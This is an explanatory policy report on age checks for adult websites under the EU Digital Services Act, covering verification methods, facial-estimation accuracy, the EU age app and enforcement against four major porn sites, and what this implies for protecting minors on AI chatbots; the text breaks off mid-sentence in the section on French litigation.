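# Age checks on adult websites under the EU Digital Services Act, and what their enforcement record shows about keeping minors safe on AI chatbots

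## The argument from adult sites to chatbots, and the EU law behind it

Age assurance is any method an online service uses to establish a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to checking a passport. Regulators in Europe and the United States have spent years trying to make pornography sites use it to keep minors out. Attention has now moved to chatbots, AI systems such as ChatGPT that answer users in conversation. Does the experience with adult sites predict what will happen when chatbots must also check age?

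The European Union's experience with age checks on adult sites comes mostly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on services that carry other people's content. In May 2025, the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos (*Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content*, 2025). Those cases concern sexual content, but chatbots also raise concerns about content that encourages or describes self-harm. The two kinds of content differ in ways that affect how a provider should respond.

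### The five premises

Anyone who carries a lesson over from adult sites to chatbots, whether hopeful or gloomy, relies on some version of these premises:

1. Enforcement has made adult platforms check age effectively. A site that has installed a check satisfies this only if the check actually stops most of the minors who meet it.
2. Duties of the same kind bind chatbot providers. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA, but that leaves open which duties follow, and what binds every other chatbot.
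3. The same checks would work on a chatbot.
4. Users would evade them in the same ways. On adult sites some use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, and others leave for a site that does not check.
5. Stopping minors at the entrance is what protects them.

*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) sets out an early version of the dispute. Age-check laws are written for services with a stock of existing content. Most of the American state laws, for example, apply once a substantial share of a site's material, typically a third, is pornographic. A chatbot composes each answer when the user asks, so there is nothing to count or label in advance. This is a difficulty for premise 2, since a law written for existing content may not cover a chatbot. It is also a difficulty for premise 5, since the same chatbot can be harmless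 in one conversation and harmful in the next.

The essay's argument about evasion, though, rests on a similarity between adult sites and chatbots. After Louisiana and other states passed their laws, some users began using VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the rules. British users did much the same in the month after the UK's checks began. Chatbot users could do so too, perhaps with worse results, because a determined teenager can use an offshore provider or run an open model on a home computer with few or no safeguards.

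A failed premise does not automatically favour one side. Premise 4 might be false because people are attached to a particular chatbot that remembers their past conversations, and would rather pass an age check than switch. That would weaken the pessimist's argument about VPNs and unchecked competitors. If premise 1 is false and adult sites never checked ages properly, the optimist loses a success story, but the pessimist also loses evidence, because a check that hardly existed cannot show that checks fail. Premise 5 is the oddest case, because if a minor's safety depends mainly on what the chatbot will say, both the optimist's hopes for a perfect age check and the pessimist's fears about a leaky one are exaggerated.

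### How many minors are concerned

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,358 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September 2022 for its report *Teens and Pornography*. 73% said they had watched pornography online, and the average age at first viewing was 12. The survey is four years old and relies on what teenagers were willing to admit. It was also done before the first of the recent American age-check laws took effect, in Louisiana in January 2023, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what checks have achieved.

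The same organisation has newer figures for chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents its October 2026 census, a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. About 65% had used AI in their free time. Use rises with age, from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. At least weekly, 47% of teenagers and 26% of those aged 9 to 12 use it. The single-age figures are rough. If the sample were split evenly by age, there would be about 135 children at each age, and the 36% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

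The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, and the institute concludes that age gating does not appear to be working. That seems right for a stated minimum age, which is a much weaker barrier than a document check. But the survey figures do not separate children who lied about their age from those who used a parent's account, and they do not show how well a stricter check would work.

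The census also gives an indirect clue about whether children would try to evade age checks on chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones said they enjoy AI "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey. ChatGPT was named by 4% of respondents as the one platform they could not live without. Children who treat a chatbot as a tool may not try hard to get past a check, although they may try harder if it does their homework.

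*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice, but only 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

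Much of the sample behind the 33% was over 18, so it is not a figure for minors. It also does not measure the reach of companion chatbots, which companies design or market as friends or partners, because people can use general-purpose chatbots as companions too. A law aimed only at companion chatbots would miss an unknown part of this use.

Some European evidence supports this. Ipsos BVA surveyed people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026 for the French privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026), though the sample again included adults. Most American children say they use chatbots for help with homework and because they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, according to NPR's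 *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

The pornography figure counts minors who have already seen what regulators want to keep from them, whereas most minors who have used a chatbot have probably asked it about schoolwork. The chatbot surveys count opportunities for harm, and none of them measures what share of those opportunities end in sexual or self-harm content. The figures therefore don't show that the two problems are about equally large.

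### How the Digital Services Act sorts and supervises services

The DSA entered into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), a set of slides on the protection of minors, divides online services into four nested groups, with duties that increase as the groups narrow. The widest group is intermediary services, which include internet access providers and domain name registries. Some of these are hosting services, which store information that users supply. Some hosting services are online platforms, and the narrowest group is very large online platforms.

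The text that the Council of the EU published when the law was adopted defines an online platform, the third group, as a hosting service that, at a user's request, "stores and disseminates information to the public". "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. A video site where anyone can watch what others upload fits this definition easily. A chatbot that writes an answer for one person in a private conversation fits less well. A service that is not an intermediary at all falls outside the DSA.

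A platform enters the innermost group, very large online platforms (VLOPs), when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and the Commission formally designates it. Search engines can be designated at the same threshold as very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The heavier duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service with 60 million users that the Commission has not designated has only the ordinary duties.

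Article 19, reproduced in EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*, exempts micro and small enterprises from nearly all the rules specific to online platforms, including the one on minors. EU law counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Many adult sites could operate within those limits, and so could a companion app.

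Supervision follows the same division. Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, and the country where a company has its main EU establishment supervises that company. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties on VLOPs and VLOSEs. It can also enforce the ordinary duties against them, and the home country may do so if the Commission has not opened a case. If a company has no EU establishment, the country where its legal representative is based supervises it. If it has failed to appoint a representative, any member state can act. The law therefore formally covers a site run from outside Europe, but collecting a fine from it can be difficult.

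The Commission or a national authority can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Supplying incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to 1%, and a company that keeps defying a decision can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Before the Commission finds a breach, it must send the company preliminary findings, which explain what it thinks has gone wrong, and allow at least 14 days for a reply. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of pursuing the case.

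Cutting off access to a service is a last resort. The national coordinator must first have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must be causing serious harm and involve a criminal offence that threatens someone's life or safety. The coordinator can then ask a court to restrict access temporarily, initially for four weeks. A site that lets teenagers past a weak age check would not obviously meet these conditions, so enforcement depends mostly on fines and the threat of fines.

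### What the law requires for minors

The general rule, Article 28(1), requires providers of online platforms "accessible to minors" to keep minors' privacy, safety and security at a high level, through measures that are suitable and proportionate to the risk. The article does not mention age checks. It also does not mention search engines, so a service that the Commission designates only as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) has the heavier duties described below but not this one.

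A platform whose terms forbid minors still counts as accessible to them, and so remains subject to Article 28(1), if it takes no effective measure to keep them out. The European Commission took this position in its 2025 consultation draft, *Article 28 DSA Guidelines for Public Consultation*, which uses pornography sites as the example.

Article 28(3) complicates this by specifying that compliance with Article 28 does not oblige a provider to process additional personal data to assess whether a user is a minor. *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026), a client alert from the law firm King & Spalding, describes a dual obligation to protect children while collecting no more data than necessary, and calls the balance "extremely difficult to strike" in practice. A provider could go further and argue that it does not have to check anyone's age.

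The Commission does not accept that. Its guidelines of July 2025 call for age verification, meaning proof from an identity document or another verified source, on high-risk platforms such as pornography sites. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will use them as a benchmark when it judges compliance. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) treats Article 28(3) as a limit on how a provider checks age. The provider should process only the age information it strictly needs, ideally a yes or no on whether the user is over 18, and should not use the check to identify or track people. This reading is workable, but it goes beyond the text of Article 28(3), which removes a duty and does not address which methods a provider may choose.

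The Commission has a stronger legal basis for the largest services. Article 34 requires very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs) to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design and use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on the rights of the child, the protection of minors, and users' physical and mental well-being. That wording is broad enough to cover both sexual and self-harm content.

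Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has identified. These "may include" age verification and parental controls, among others, so a company can argue that something else works better. The limit in Article 28(3) is worded to cover only the obligations in Article 28, so on a plain reading it gives a VLOP no defence when the Commission relies on Article 35, although general data protection law still applies. A smaller platform can still invoke the limit, because Article 35 does not apply to it.

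Article 37 also requires each VLOP or VLOSE to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The auditors may not take a fee that depends on the result, may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than ten years running. Their opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and either of the last two must come with recommendations. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or justifying why it won't. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, along with its risk assessment and the measures it took, though it may remove confidential passages from the public versions.

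## Methods of checking age and how reliable each is

Companies and lawmakers often use "age verification" for anything from a tick box to a passport check. It helps to separate four methods:

- Self-declaration: the user types in a date of birth or clicks "I am over 18", and nobody checks the answer.
- Age estimation: software works out a probable age from a physical feature, usually the face.
- Age inference: software works out a probable age from behaviour or account data, such as what a user writes and when. Some companies call this age prediction.
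- Age verification: the user proves their age with an identity document or another verified source.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) have only three categories of age check and do not mention inference. They define estimation as any method that shows a user is "likely to be of a certain age", which includes inference. In practice, however, a camera can be used to estimate the age of a first-time user, whereas an inference system, of the kind some chatbot companies run, needs a history of use.

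In its Recommendation of 29 April 2026, the European Commission defines age verification more narrowly than the guidelines do, as a method that relies on electronic identification. A site that asks for a photo of a passport is verifying age under the guidelines, but probably not under the Recommendation.

A credit card counts as age verification only where banks issue credit cards solely to adults, and only if the site can tell them from debit or prepaid cards, which a 14-year-old might own. Even then, it shows only that the cardholder is an adult, and a child can copy the number from a parent's card. Age-check apps have a similar weakness. If a child picks up a phone on which a parent has set up the app, the method is still verification and the proof is genuine, but it proves the parent's age.

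A service can infer a user's age from how long their account has existed. If the account was opened fifteen years ago, its holder is very probably an adult, because hardly anyone opens an account before the age of three. But the service has not checked a document, and a parent may have opened the account in a baby's name or given a child an old account of their own.

Age estimation and age verification can both use a selfie. Estimation software guesses an age from the face, while verification software matches the face to the photo on a passport and takes the date of birth from the passport.

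### Which method the Commission expects

The Commission judges every method by five criteria, and does not accept one that falls short of them as appropriate or proportionate:

- Accuracy: how well the method determines a user's age, measured against clear and public metrics.
- Reliability: whether it works at any time and in real conditions, outside the laboratory, using data from a trustworthy source.
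- Robustness: how hard it is for minors to get round, considering how old those minors are.
- Non-intrusiveness: how much it interferes with users' rights. If two methods work equally well, the provider should choose the less intrusive one, and it may never keep or reuse the data for another purpose.
- Non-discrimination: whether it is suitable and available for all minors, whatever their disability, language, sex, religion or ethnic background.

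The Commission rules out self-declaration as a way of meeting Article 28(1) because it is not accurate or robust enough. The Commission's *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the EU age verification app* (2026) gives Instagram and Facebook as an example. Meta, which owns both, bars children under 13, yet about 12% of under-13s in the EU use one or the other. The Commission preliminarily found that children get in by entering a false birth date and that Meta has no effective way of catching them.

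The choice between the remaining methods depends on the risk:

| Situation | Method the Commission expects |
|---|---|
| Pornography, gambling, or the sale of alcohol, tobacco or drugs | Verification |
| The provider's own terms require users to be 18 because of risks to minors | Verification |
| EU or national law sets a minimum age | Verification |
| Other risks that no milder measure reduces as effectively | Verification |
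| The provider's own terms set a minimum age below 18 because of risks to minors | Estimation |
| Medium risks that milder measures cannot reduce | Estimation |

A provider that closes its platform to under-18s because it has identified risks to them should therefore verify age even if no law requires it. If only part of a platform is risky, the Commission prefers age checks on that part rather than on the whole service. It also wants age checks used alongside the other protections in the guidelines, such as safer default settings, and never in place of them.

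Adult sites may temporarily use age estimation if no suitable verification method is available yet and they can prove that their estimates perform comparably to verification. This exception should end by the first review of the guidelines, although the Commission may adjust the date to fit the rollout of its own app. If the rollout is slow, sites could therefore argue for keeping face scans longer.

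A platform that estimates users' ages should use a system from an independent third party or have its own system independently audited. Every platform that checks ages should offer at least two methods and a way to complain about a wrong result.

### How the EU age verification app works

The Commission has designed an app meant to satisfy all five criteria. It has published a blueprint, with technical specifications and open-source code, that governments and companies can adapt. The app is a stopgap until the EU Digital Identity Wallets, which are phone apps for storing and sharing official documents, become available. Every member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026.

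The process has five steps:

1. The user installs the app and proves their age once to a provider of age proofs, for example with a national electronic ID.
2. The provider issues a signed digital attestation that the user is over 18. It does not contain a name or an exact age.
3. The phone stores the attestation.
4. When the user opens an adult site, the site asks for proof of age and the app presents it. The site learns only whether the user is over 18, yes or no.
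5. The site checks that the proof is valid and comes from a trusted provider, then lets the user in.

The Commission calls a system "double-blind" if the site does not learn who the user is and the provider does not learn which sites the user visits. Leaving the name off the attestation is not enough, because each attestation has a digital signature, a long number that differs from one attestation to the next. If a phone showed the same attestation everywhere, two sites could compare records and see that the same person had visited both. A provider that had kept a copy could then identify that person.

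A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, closes this gap. For each visit, the phone creates a new proof that it holds a valid attestation but never shows the signature itself, so the sites have nothing to compare. Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg, quoted in heise online's *EU age verification app*, calls this unlinkability the prerequisite for real privacy. The Recommendation includes zero-knowledge proofs among the safeguards age verification should have.

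The Commission plans to publish two lists, one of approved providers of age proofs and one of approved apps, so that sites can reject proofs from unknown issuers or counterfeit apps. Public bodies and private companies can both apply. They must meet the requirements of a new EU Age Verification Scheme, and the Commission will remove any that stop meeting them. The scheme and the lists were not yet in place when Virkkunen presented the Recommendation in April.

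The Recommendation asked member states to submit a plan by 30 June 2026 and to make an app or wallet with the age check available by 31 December 2026. EU recommendations are not binding, so a state faces no penalty just for missing these dates, but the separate duty to provide a wallet is binding.

The limits on what member states may require of websites are less clear. The Commission encourages states to mandate methods that conform to the EU scheme, but also maintains that they cannot impose age verification duties on online platforms, because the DSA already harmonises those duties. On that view, a state may set a minimum age for a type of platform, but the duty to check users' ages comes from EU law.

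The rollout of the EU's age verification app started with a pilot in Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain, according to IAPP's *European Commission's age verification app 'technically ready,' rollout to come*. On 15 April 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the technology was ready (European Commission, *European age verification app to keep children safe online*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Commission expected only "a handful" of states to launch their first national versions in the following months.

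The EU now also intends to use its age-verification app to check ages under a planned social media ban for children under 13, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with the wallets as the long-term means of verification.

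### Security flaws, and who is holding the phone

The day after von der Leyen's announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore claimed to have hacked the app in under two minutes. Biometric Update's *New version of EU age verification app to follow biometrics bypass* reports independent developers' claims that flaws in the app could expose sensitive data stored on the phone, including biometrics, and let someone bypass its biometric lock.

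The Brussels Times' *European Commission still needs to tinker with age verification app* reports that the Commission acknowledged the age verification app needed more work. A spokesperson pointed out that the Commission had published the code for transparency, and an official said a new version was coming. The European Commission (2026) also asked member states to have independent third parties examine the security of their national apps.

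This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Developers publish code so that others can find its faults, and Kinghorn notes in *Security researchers hacked the demo version of the European Commission's new age* that the version that failed was a demo. The reported flaws were in how the app protected itself and its data on the phone, and they do not show that the cryptography behind the proof is broken. But weak protection is a serious fault in an age check, because the person most likely to exploit it is a teenager with a parent's phone. Moore makes a similar point in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, saying that "the threat actor is the user". Unlike users of most security systems, the user of an age check may want the protection to fail.

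Even a perfect app can only show that it holds a valid proof issued to an adult. A fingerprint or face lock ties the phone to its owner more closely, but some families register several people's fingerprints on one device, and a parent can unlock a phone and hand it over. An older friend can also pass the check for a teenager. To address this, the Commission says adult sites should prevent account sharing and check age at every visit. That would stop a minor from using an account an adult has already unlocked, but not from borrowing the phone each time.

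The privacy design makes it harder to catch adults who share their proof of age with minors. If nobody can link two uses of the same proof, a site cannot detect that one 19-year-old's phone has been used to verify thirty classmates. Limiting how often a phone can issue proofs would help a little but would also inconvenience adults who visit many sites. Users can also avoid the check altogether, for example with a VPN.

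### How accurate facial age estimation is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most detailed public test of facial age estimation. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on millions of official photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report the results, with updates to August 2025 that cover 33 algorithms. (NIST uses "age verification" for software that looks at a face and answers yes or no to an age limit. In the terms used here, that is still estimation.)

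For people aged 18 to 24, the lowest average error was 1.9 years, on arrest photographs, and the highest was more than ten years, on visa photographs. Picture quality makes a large difference. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British supplier of age checks, had an average error of 2.4 years on arrest photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border. A selfie taken in a bedroom at night is probably closer in quality to the webcam pictures.

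A site cannot work out from an average error how many minors will get through, so NIST also tests a rule that many shops use for alcohol. Anyone who looks 25 or older may pass, and anyone who looks younger needs another check. On the immigration-office photographs, the best algorithm let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst let through 52%, with a median of about 8%.

A strict algorithm usually sends more adults to a second check. These four results on the same photographs show the range, with the adult figure giving equal weight to every age from 18 to 71:

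| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass as 25 | Adults who need a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| Regula (000) | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Viante (000) | 37.3% | 3.6% |

Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms let through more girls than boys, so the same rule usually protects girls less well. With Yoti's newest algorithm, 5.6% of girls passed as 25, compared with 0.8% of boys.

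Results also differ widely by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity. One algorithm from Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 2% of those born in Eastern Europe, and none of the Eastern European boys in the sample. The groups are small, so the East African figure could be off by several percentage points, but the gap between the regions is much wider than that.

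NIST does not measure skin tone, which Hanaoka and colleagues consider technically problematic to recover from a photograph. They also argue that software will respond to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. The results therefore show unequal treatment of people from different regions, but not how much of it comes from skin tone.

More recent submissions have improved, though sites that use older products don't benefit. In the update of 15 May 2026, the lowest rate of minors passing the age-25 threshold was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Innovatrics and Cognitec had reduced their errors on East African faces. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February an algorithm from the American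 company ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission.

NIST's test excludes disguises, make-up, and attempts to fool the camera, such as holding up a picture of someone older. Its figures are therefore evidence about accuracy and non-discrimination, but not about robustness. They also do not apply to age inference, which does not use faces.

### A worked example

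Sites set the threshold well above the legal age because age estimates can be off by several years. For example, if a system's estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, about two-thirds of its estimates fall within 3 years of the true age.

If the errors in age estimates have a standard deviation of three years, an estimate is at least one year too high about 37% of the time, which is enough for a 17-year-old to pass a threshold of 18. To pass a threshold of 25, the same person needs an estimate at least eight years too high, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

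The 25 threshold inconveniences young adults. A 22-year-old passes only if the estimate is at least three years too high, so 84% of 22-year-olds need a second check.

| Threshold | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who need a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | 37% | 9% |
| 21 | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 84% |

With the threshold set at 25, only about 5% of 30-year-olds would still need a second check. But a site that advertises a quick face scan will usually also ask adults in their early twenties for a document or an app.

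Real systems do worse than this example. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years has an average error of about 2.4 years. Three algorithms in NIST's test had a similar average error, 2.3 or 2.4 years, for 18- to 24-year-olds on the immigration-office photographs, but they passed between 4% and 5% of 17-year-olds at the threshold of 25, about ten times the predicted 0.4%. This is probably because errors are not purely random. Some people look old for their age, and the software overestimates the ages of some groups more than others.

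NIST found both random and consistent errors in age estimates from a series of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. The estimates varied from day to day and were about five years too high for much of the series. Random errors give minors more chances to pass if a site allows retries. If each attempt were independent, a 17-year-old with three tries at the 18 threshold would get in about 75% of the time. A minor whose age the software consistently overestimates may pass on the first try.

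The Commission's guidelines reject two practices of an invented social network, SadMedia. It enforces a minimum age of 13 with software that is supposedly accurate to within two years, and in another version of the example it invites users who fail the check to try again.

The SadMedia example also shows a problem with the Commission's expectation that services will use age estimation for minimum ages below 18. A margin of seven years works for a threshold of 18 because a 22-year-old who fails can show a document. It makes no sense for a threshold of 13, because it would turn away most of the teenagers the service is supposed to admit, many of whom have no identity document of their own. Software tends to be more accurate on children than on adults, but the average errors in NIST's tests suggest that a 12-year-old and a 14-year-old will remain hard to tell apart.

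### Privacy and exclusion

Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, a researcher at the Brussels Privacy Hub, argues in *The Commission's approach to age assurance* that the Commission has been too quick to call these methods proportionate and has sidelined key data protection concerns.

Others are more positive. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2025), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, called the recommendations in the draft guidelines "very clear and practical". 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) praises the final version for its strong emphasis on data protection. 5Rights is a children's rights charity that campaigns for stricter protection of minors online, so its support is less surprising than the regulators'.

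The Commission's guidelines require a provider to assess whether an age check is proportionate before introducing one, and to publish the result. For pornography and gambling, the Commission has already judged age checks proportionate, which leaves the provider little to assess. The Commission also states that following the guidelines does not guarantee compliance with data protection law, so a privacy regulator could still object to a particular check.

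The most concrete fear is a leak. TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem* cites a breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord that exposed the records of more than 70,000 users. The breach is a good argument against sending documents to a website or its contractor. It is a weaker one against the EU app, which is designed so that sites never receive the documents, as long as the phone stores them safely or not at all. Estimating a user's age isn't necessarily less intrusive either. The Commission points out that a less accurate method may process more personal data than an accurate one. For example, a system that infers age from months of private messages processes far more personal data than a site that receives only a yes or no.

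Moore worries about privacy-friendly checks that minors can easily get round, because he expects lawmakers to respond with more intrusive ones. The Commission can reply that the app's current rules forbid tracking, but those rules do not bind future legislators.

Critics also question whether a separate app is needed. Thomas Lohninger of the digital rights group Epicenter.works, quoted by heise online, would rather see the Commission enforce the laws it already has. Lehmann, another expert quoted there, considers the app of little use because it departs from established standards on important security points. The Commission argues that the app fills the gap until the wallets are ready and uses specifications aligned with them. That argument is weaker if both arrive at the end of 2026, because the app would then have little time to serve as a stopgap.

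Age checks can also shut out adults who lack a suitable phone or an electronic ID. The French technology site Developpez.com objects, in *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS oblige tout le monde*, that the European age verification app forces everyone to use Android or iOS, which ties a public service to Google and Apple.

The Commission addresses this with a rule that platforms should offer more than one method and a way to contest mistakes. This should prevent outright exclusion, but the alternatives will often be worse for privacy. Someone who cannot use the app may have to choose between scanning their face and uploading a passport, and a young-looking adult without a passport could fail both.

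## Enforcement against adult platforms by the Commission and national regulators

"Enforcement" can mean that a regulator took a legal step, that a company changed its service, or that fewer minors saw pornography. Headlines tend to report the first as if the other two had followed. Premise 1, that enforcement has made adult platforms check age effectively, requires all three. A fine doesn't keep minors out if the site stays the same, and a new age check doesn't either if most teenagers can bypass it. Changes in minors' exposure are harder to establish than legal steps or changes to a service, because exposure depends heavily on VPNs and on competing sites that don't check age. The Commission has so far achieved less than France or the United Kingdom in both legal steps and changes to services.

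### The Commission's cases against four sites

The Commission designated Pornhub, XVideos and Stripchat as very large online platforms in December 2023. In June 2024 it asked all three how they protected minors, according to ABC News' *EU Commission asks 3 major porn sites to give details*. XNXX became the fourth designated porn site in July 2024 and had until November to meet the stricter rules for very large platforms, according to ABC News' *European Union adds porn site XXNX to list of online platforms*.

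On 27 May 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings against all four sites. It wanted to know whether they had suitable measures to protect minors, above all age verification, and whether they had assessed and reduced the risks to children's rights and well-being. *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* (Lacourt, 2025) lists what the Commission could do next, including carrying out inspections, imposing interim measures and accepting commitments from the companies. Interim measures would have been faster, since they can bind a company before a case ends, but the Commission followed the ordinary procedure.

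On the same day, the Commission ended Stripchat's designation because its EU audience had stayed below the 45 million threshold for an uninterrupted year. The Cyprus Radio Television Authority took over its supervision, and the general duty to protect minors continued to apply. The heavier duties would have lapsed in the autumn of 2025 under the DSA's four-month rule. The Commission nevertheless kept Stripchat in its case, presumably because the conduct in question dates from the period of designation. By July 2026, a civil society group that complained about the sector was examining only three very large porn platforms (McGrady, 2026, *EU Group Says Porn VLOPs Fall Short in Risk Assessments*).

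The Commission issued preliminary findings against all four sites on 26 March 2026. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026) gives the fullest account. The sites' terms of service restrict access to adults, but the sites let minors in. The Commission considers self-declaration, blurred pages, content warnings and "restricted to adults" labels ineffective. It also faulted the sites' risk assessments, partly for giving too much weight to business concerns such as reputation.

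Those measures fail on their own. A visitor can clear a blurred page with the same click that clears the age question, and a warning may even advertise the content behind it. The label is a tag in the page's code that parental-control software can read, so it works only on devices where a parent has switched that software on.

The companies could object that the Commission judged them by its guidelines of July 2025, which are not binding and which it published two months after opening the case. This objection has some force as an argument for a smaller fine. It is much weaker as a defence, because the duty already applied before the guidelines existed, and operators could know without them that a 13-year-old can click a button claiming to be an adult.

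According to Urfi (2026), who summarised a Financial Times report of 25 November 2026 for the Hungarian site 444, two EU officials said that the four platforms had submitted coordinated commitments, that the Commission had judged them insufficient, and that the two sides were negotiating further measures. The officials expected fines in any case, because the companies had not taken adequate steps in the past, but the size of the fines was still undecided.

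| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Commission designates Pornhub, XVideos and Stripchat | |
| June 2024 | Commission asks the three how they protect minors | 6 |
| July 2024 | Commission designates XNXX | 1 |
| May 2025 | Commission opens proceedings against all four and ends Stripchat's designation | 10 |
| March 2026 | Commission issues preliminary findings | 10 |
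| November 2026 | Financial Times reports that the commitments were inadequate | 8 |

No final decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, almost three years after the first designations and 18 months after the case opened.

This is slow, but not unusual for the DSA. The Commission sent the social network X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million for three breaches, in December 2025 (EU Law Analysis, 2025). At the same 17-month pace, the porn sites would get their decision in August 2027. Their case looks factually simpler, since anyone can test in seconds whether one click lets a visitor in, and the reported talks about fines suggest it will end sooner.

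The likely size of the fines is harder to guess. They could run into hundreds of millions of euros, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Accuses World's Biggest Porn Sites of Letting Children Watch Explicit Content* (2026). The ceiling is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so a single fine of €200 million would require a turnover above €3.3 billion, and Urfi notes that penalties near the ceiling are very rare. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million and has since backed the company's plan to put things right, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). But Temu is probably a much larger business than a porn site.

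The Commission does accept commitments that satisfy it. In November 2026 it accepted Meta's promise to give EU users of Instagram and Facebook easier ways to report illegal content and complain about moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A social network loses very little traffic by adding a reporting button. The Commission and porn sites probably find it harder to agree because a real age check may drive away a large share of a site's visitors, including adults.

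The Commission's case has so far produced only offers to change the service. In Urfi's account, minors can still reach the four sites with a single click. Where the sites restricted access further, it was usually because of a national law.

### Smaller sites

The national authorities, which supervise the smaller porn sites, launched a coordinated action against those sites on the day the Commission opened its own cases. According to Lacourt, the authorities were to share their approaches to enforcement, in particular how to identify pornographic platforms and evaluate their existing age checks.

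Eleven months later, SCL still described the coordinated action as work in progress, and it appears to have led to no published fine or order against a named site. The DSA's own limits may be part of the reason. Its rule on minors exempts small enterprises, so a coordinator cannot enforce it against a site with 20 staff and €5 million in turnover, even if the site uses a tick box to check age. The coordinated action can therefore apply only to sites that are too big for the exemption but too small for the Commission to supervise. The coordinators also cannot easily block a site, because the DSA tightly limits that power.

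### The country-of-origin rule

A national government that finds this enforcement too slow may want to pass its own law, but the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 restricts its power over sites based in other EU countries. Under the directive, an online service is subject to the law of the state where it is established, and other member states must let it operate freely. This was meant to spare companies from following a different set of rules in each member state.

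XVideos and XNXX belong to affiliated Czech companies, and Aylo, which owns Pornhub, runs it through companies in Cyprus (McGrady, 2026, *European Court Allows France's AV Checks on Foreign Porn Sites*). In principle, French parents who worry about Pornhub must therefore rely on Cypriot law and a Cypriot regulator, which has little domestic reason to spend its budget on protecting French teenagers.

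As an exception to this rule, a state may act against a service based elsewhere in the EU for certain reasons, including protecting minors, if it meets several conditions. Most of the litigation in France has been about whether the French age-check law meets these conditions.

### France's law and Aylo's withdrawal

French criminal law forbids making pornography available where a minor could see it. The law alone had little effect on foreign websites, so France let its media regulator, Arcom, send sites formal notices requiring age checks. Sites that do not comply risk being blocked. The technical conditions come from a decree of October 2021, according to PPC Land's *EU court rules states can force age checks on foreign porn sites*. The two Czech companies, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, received such notices and asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court,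 to annul the decree.
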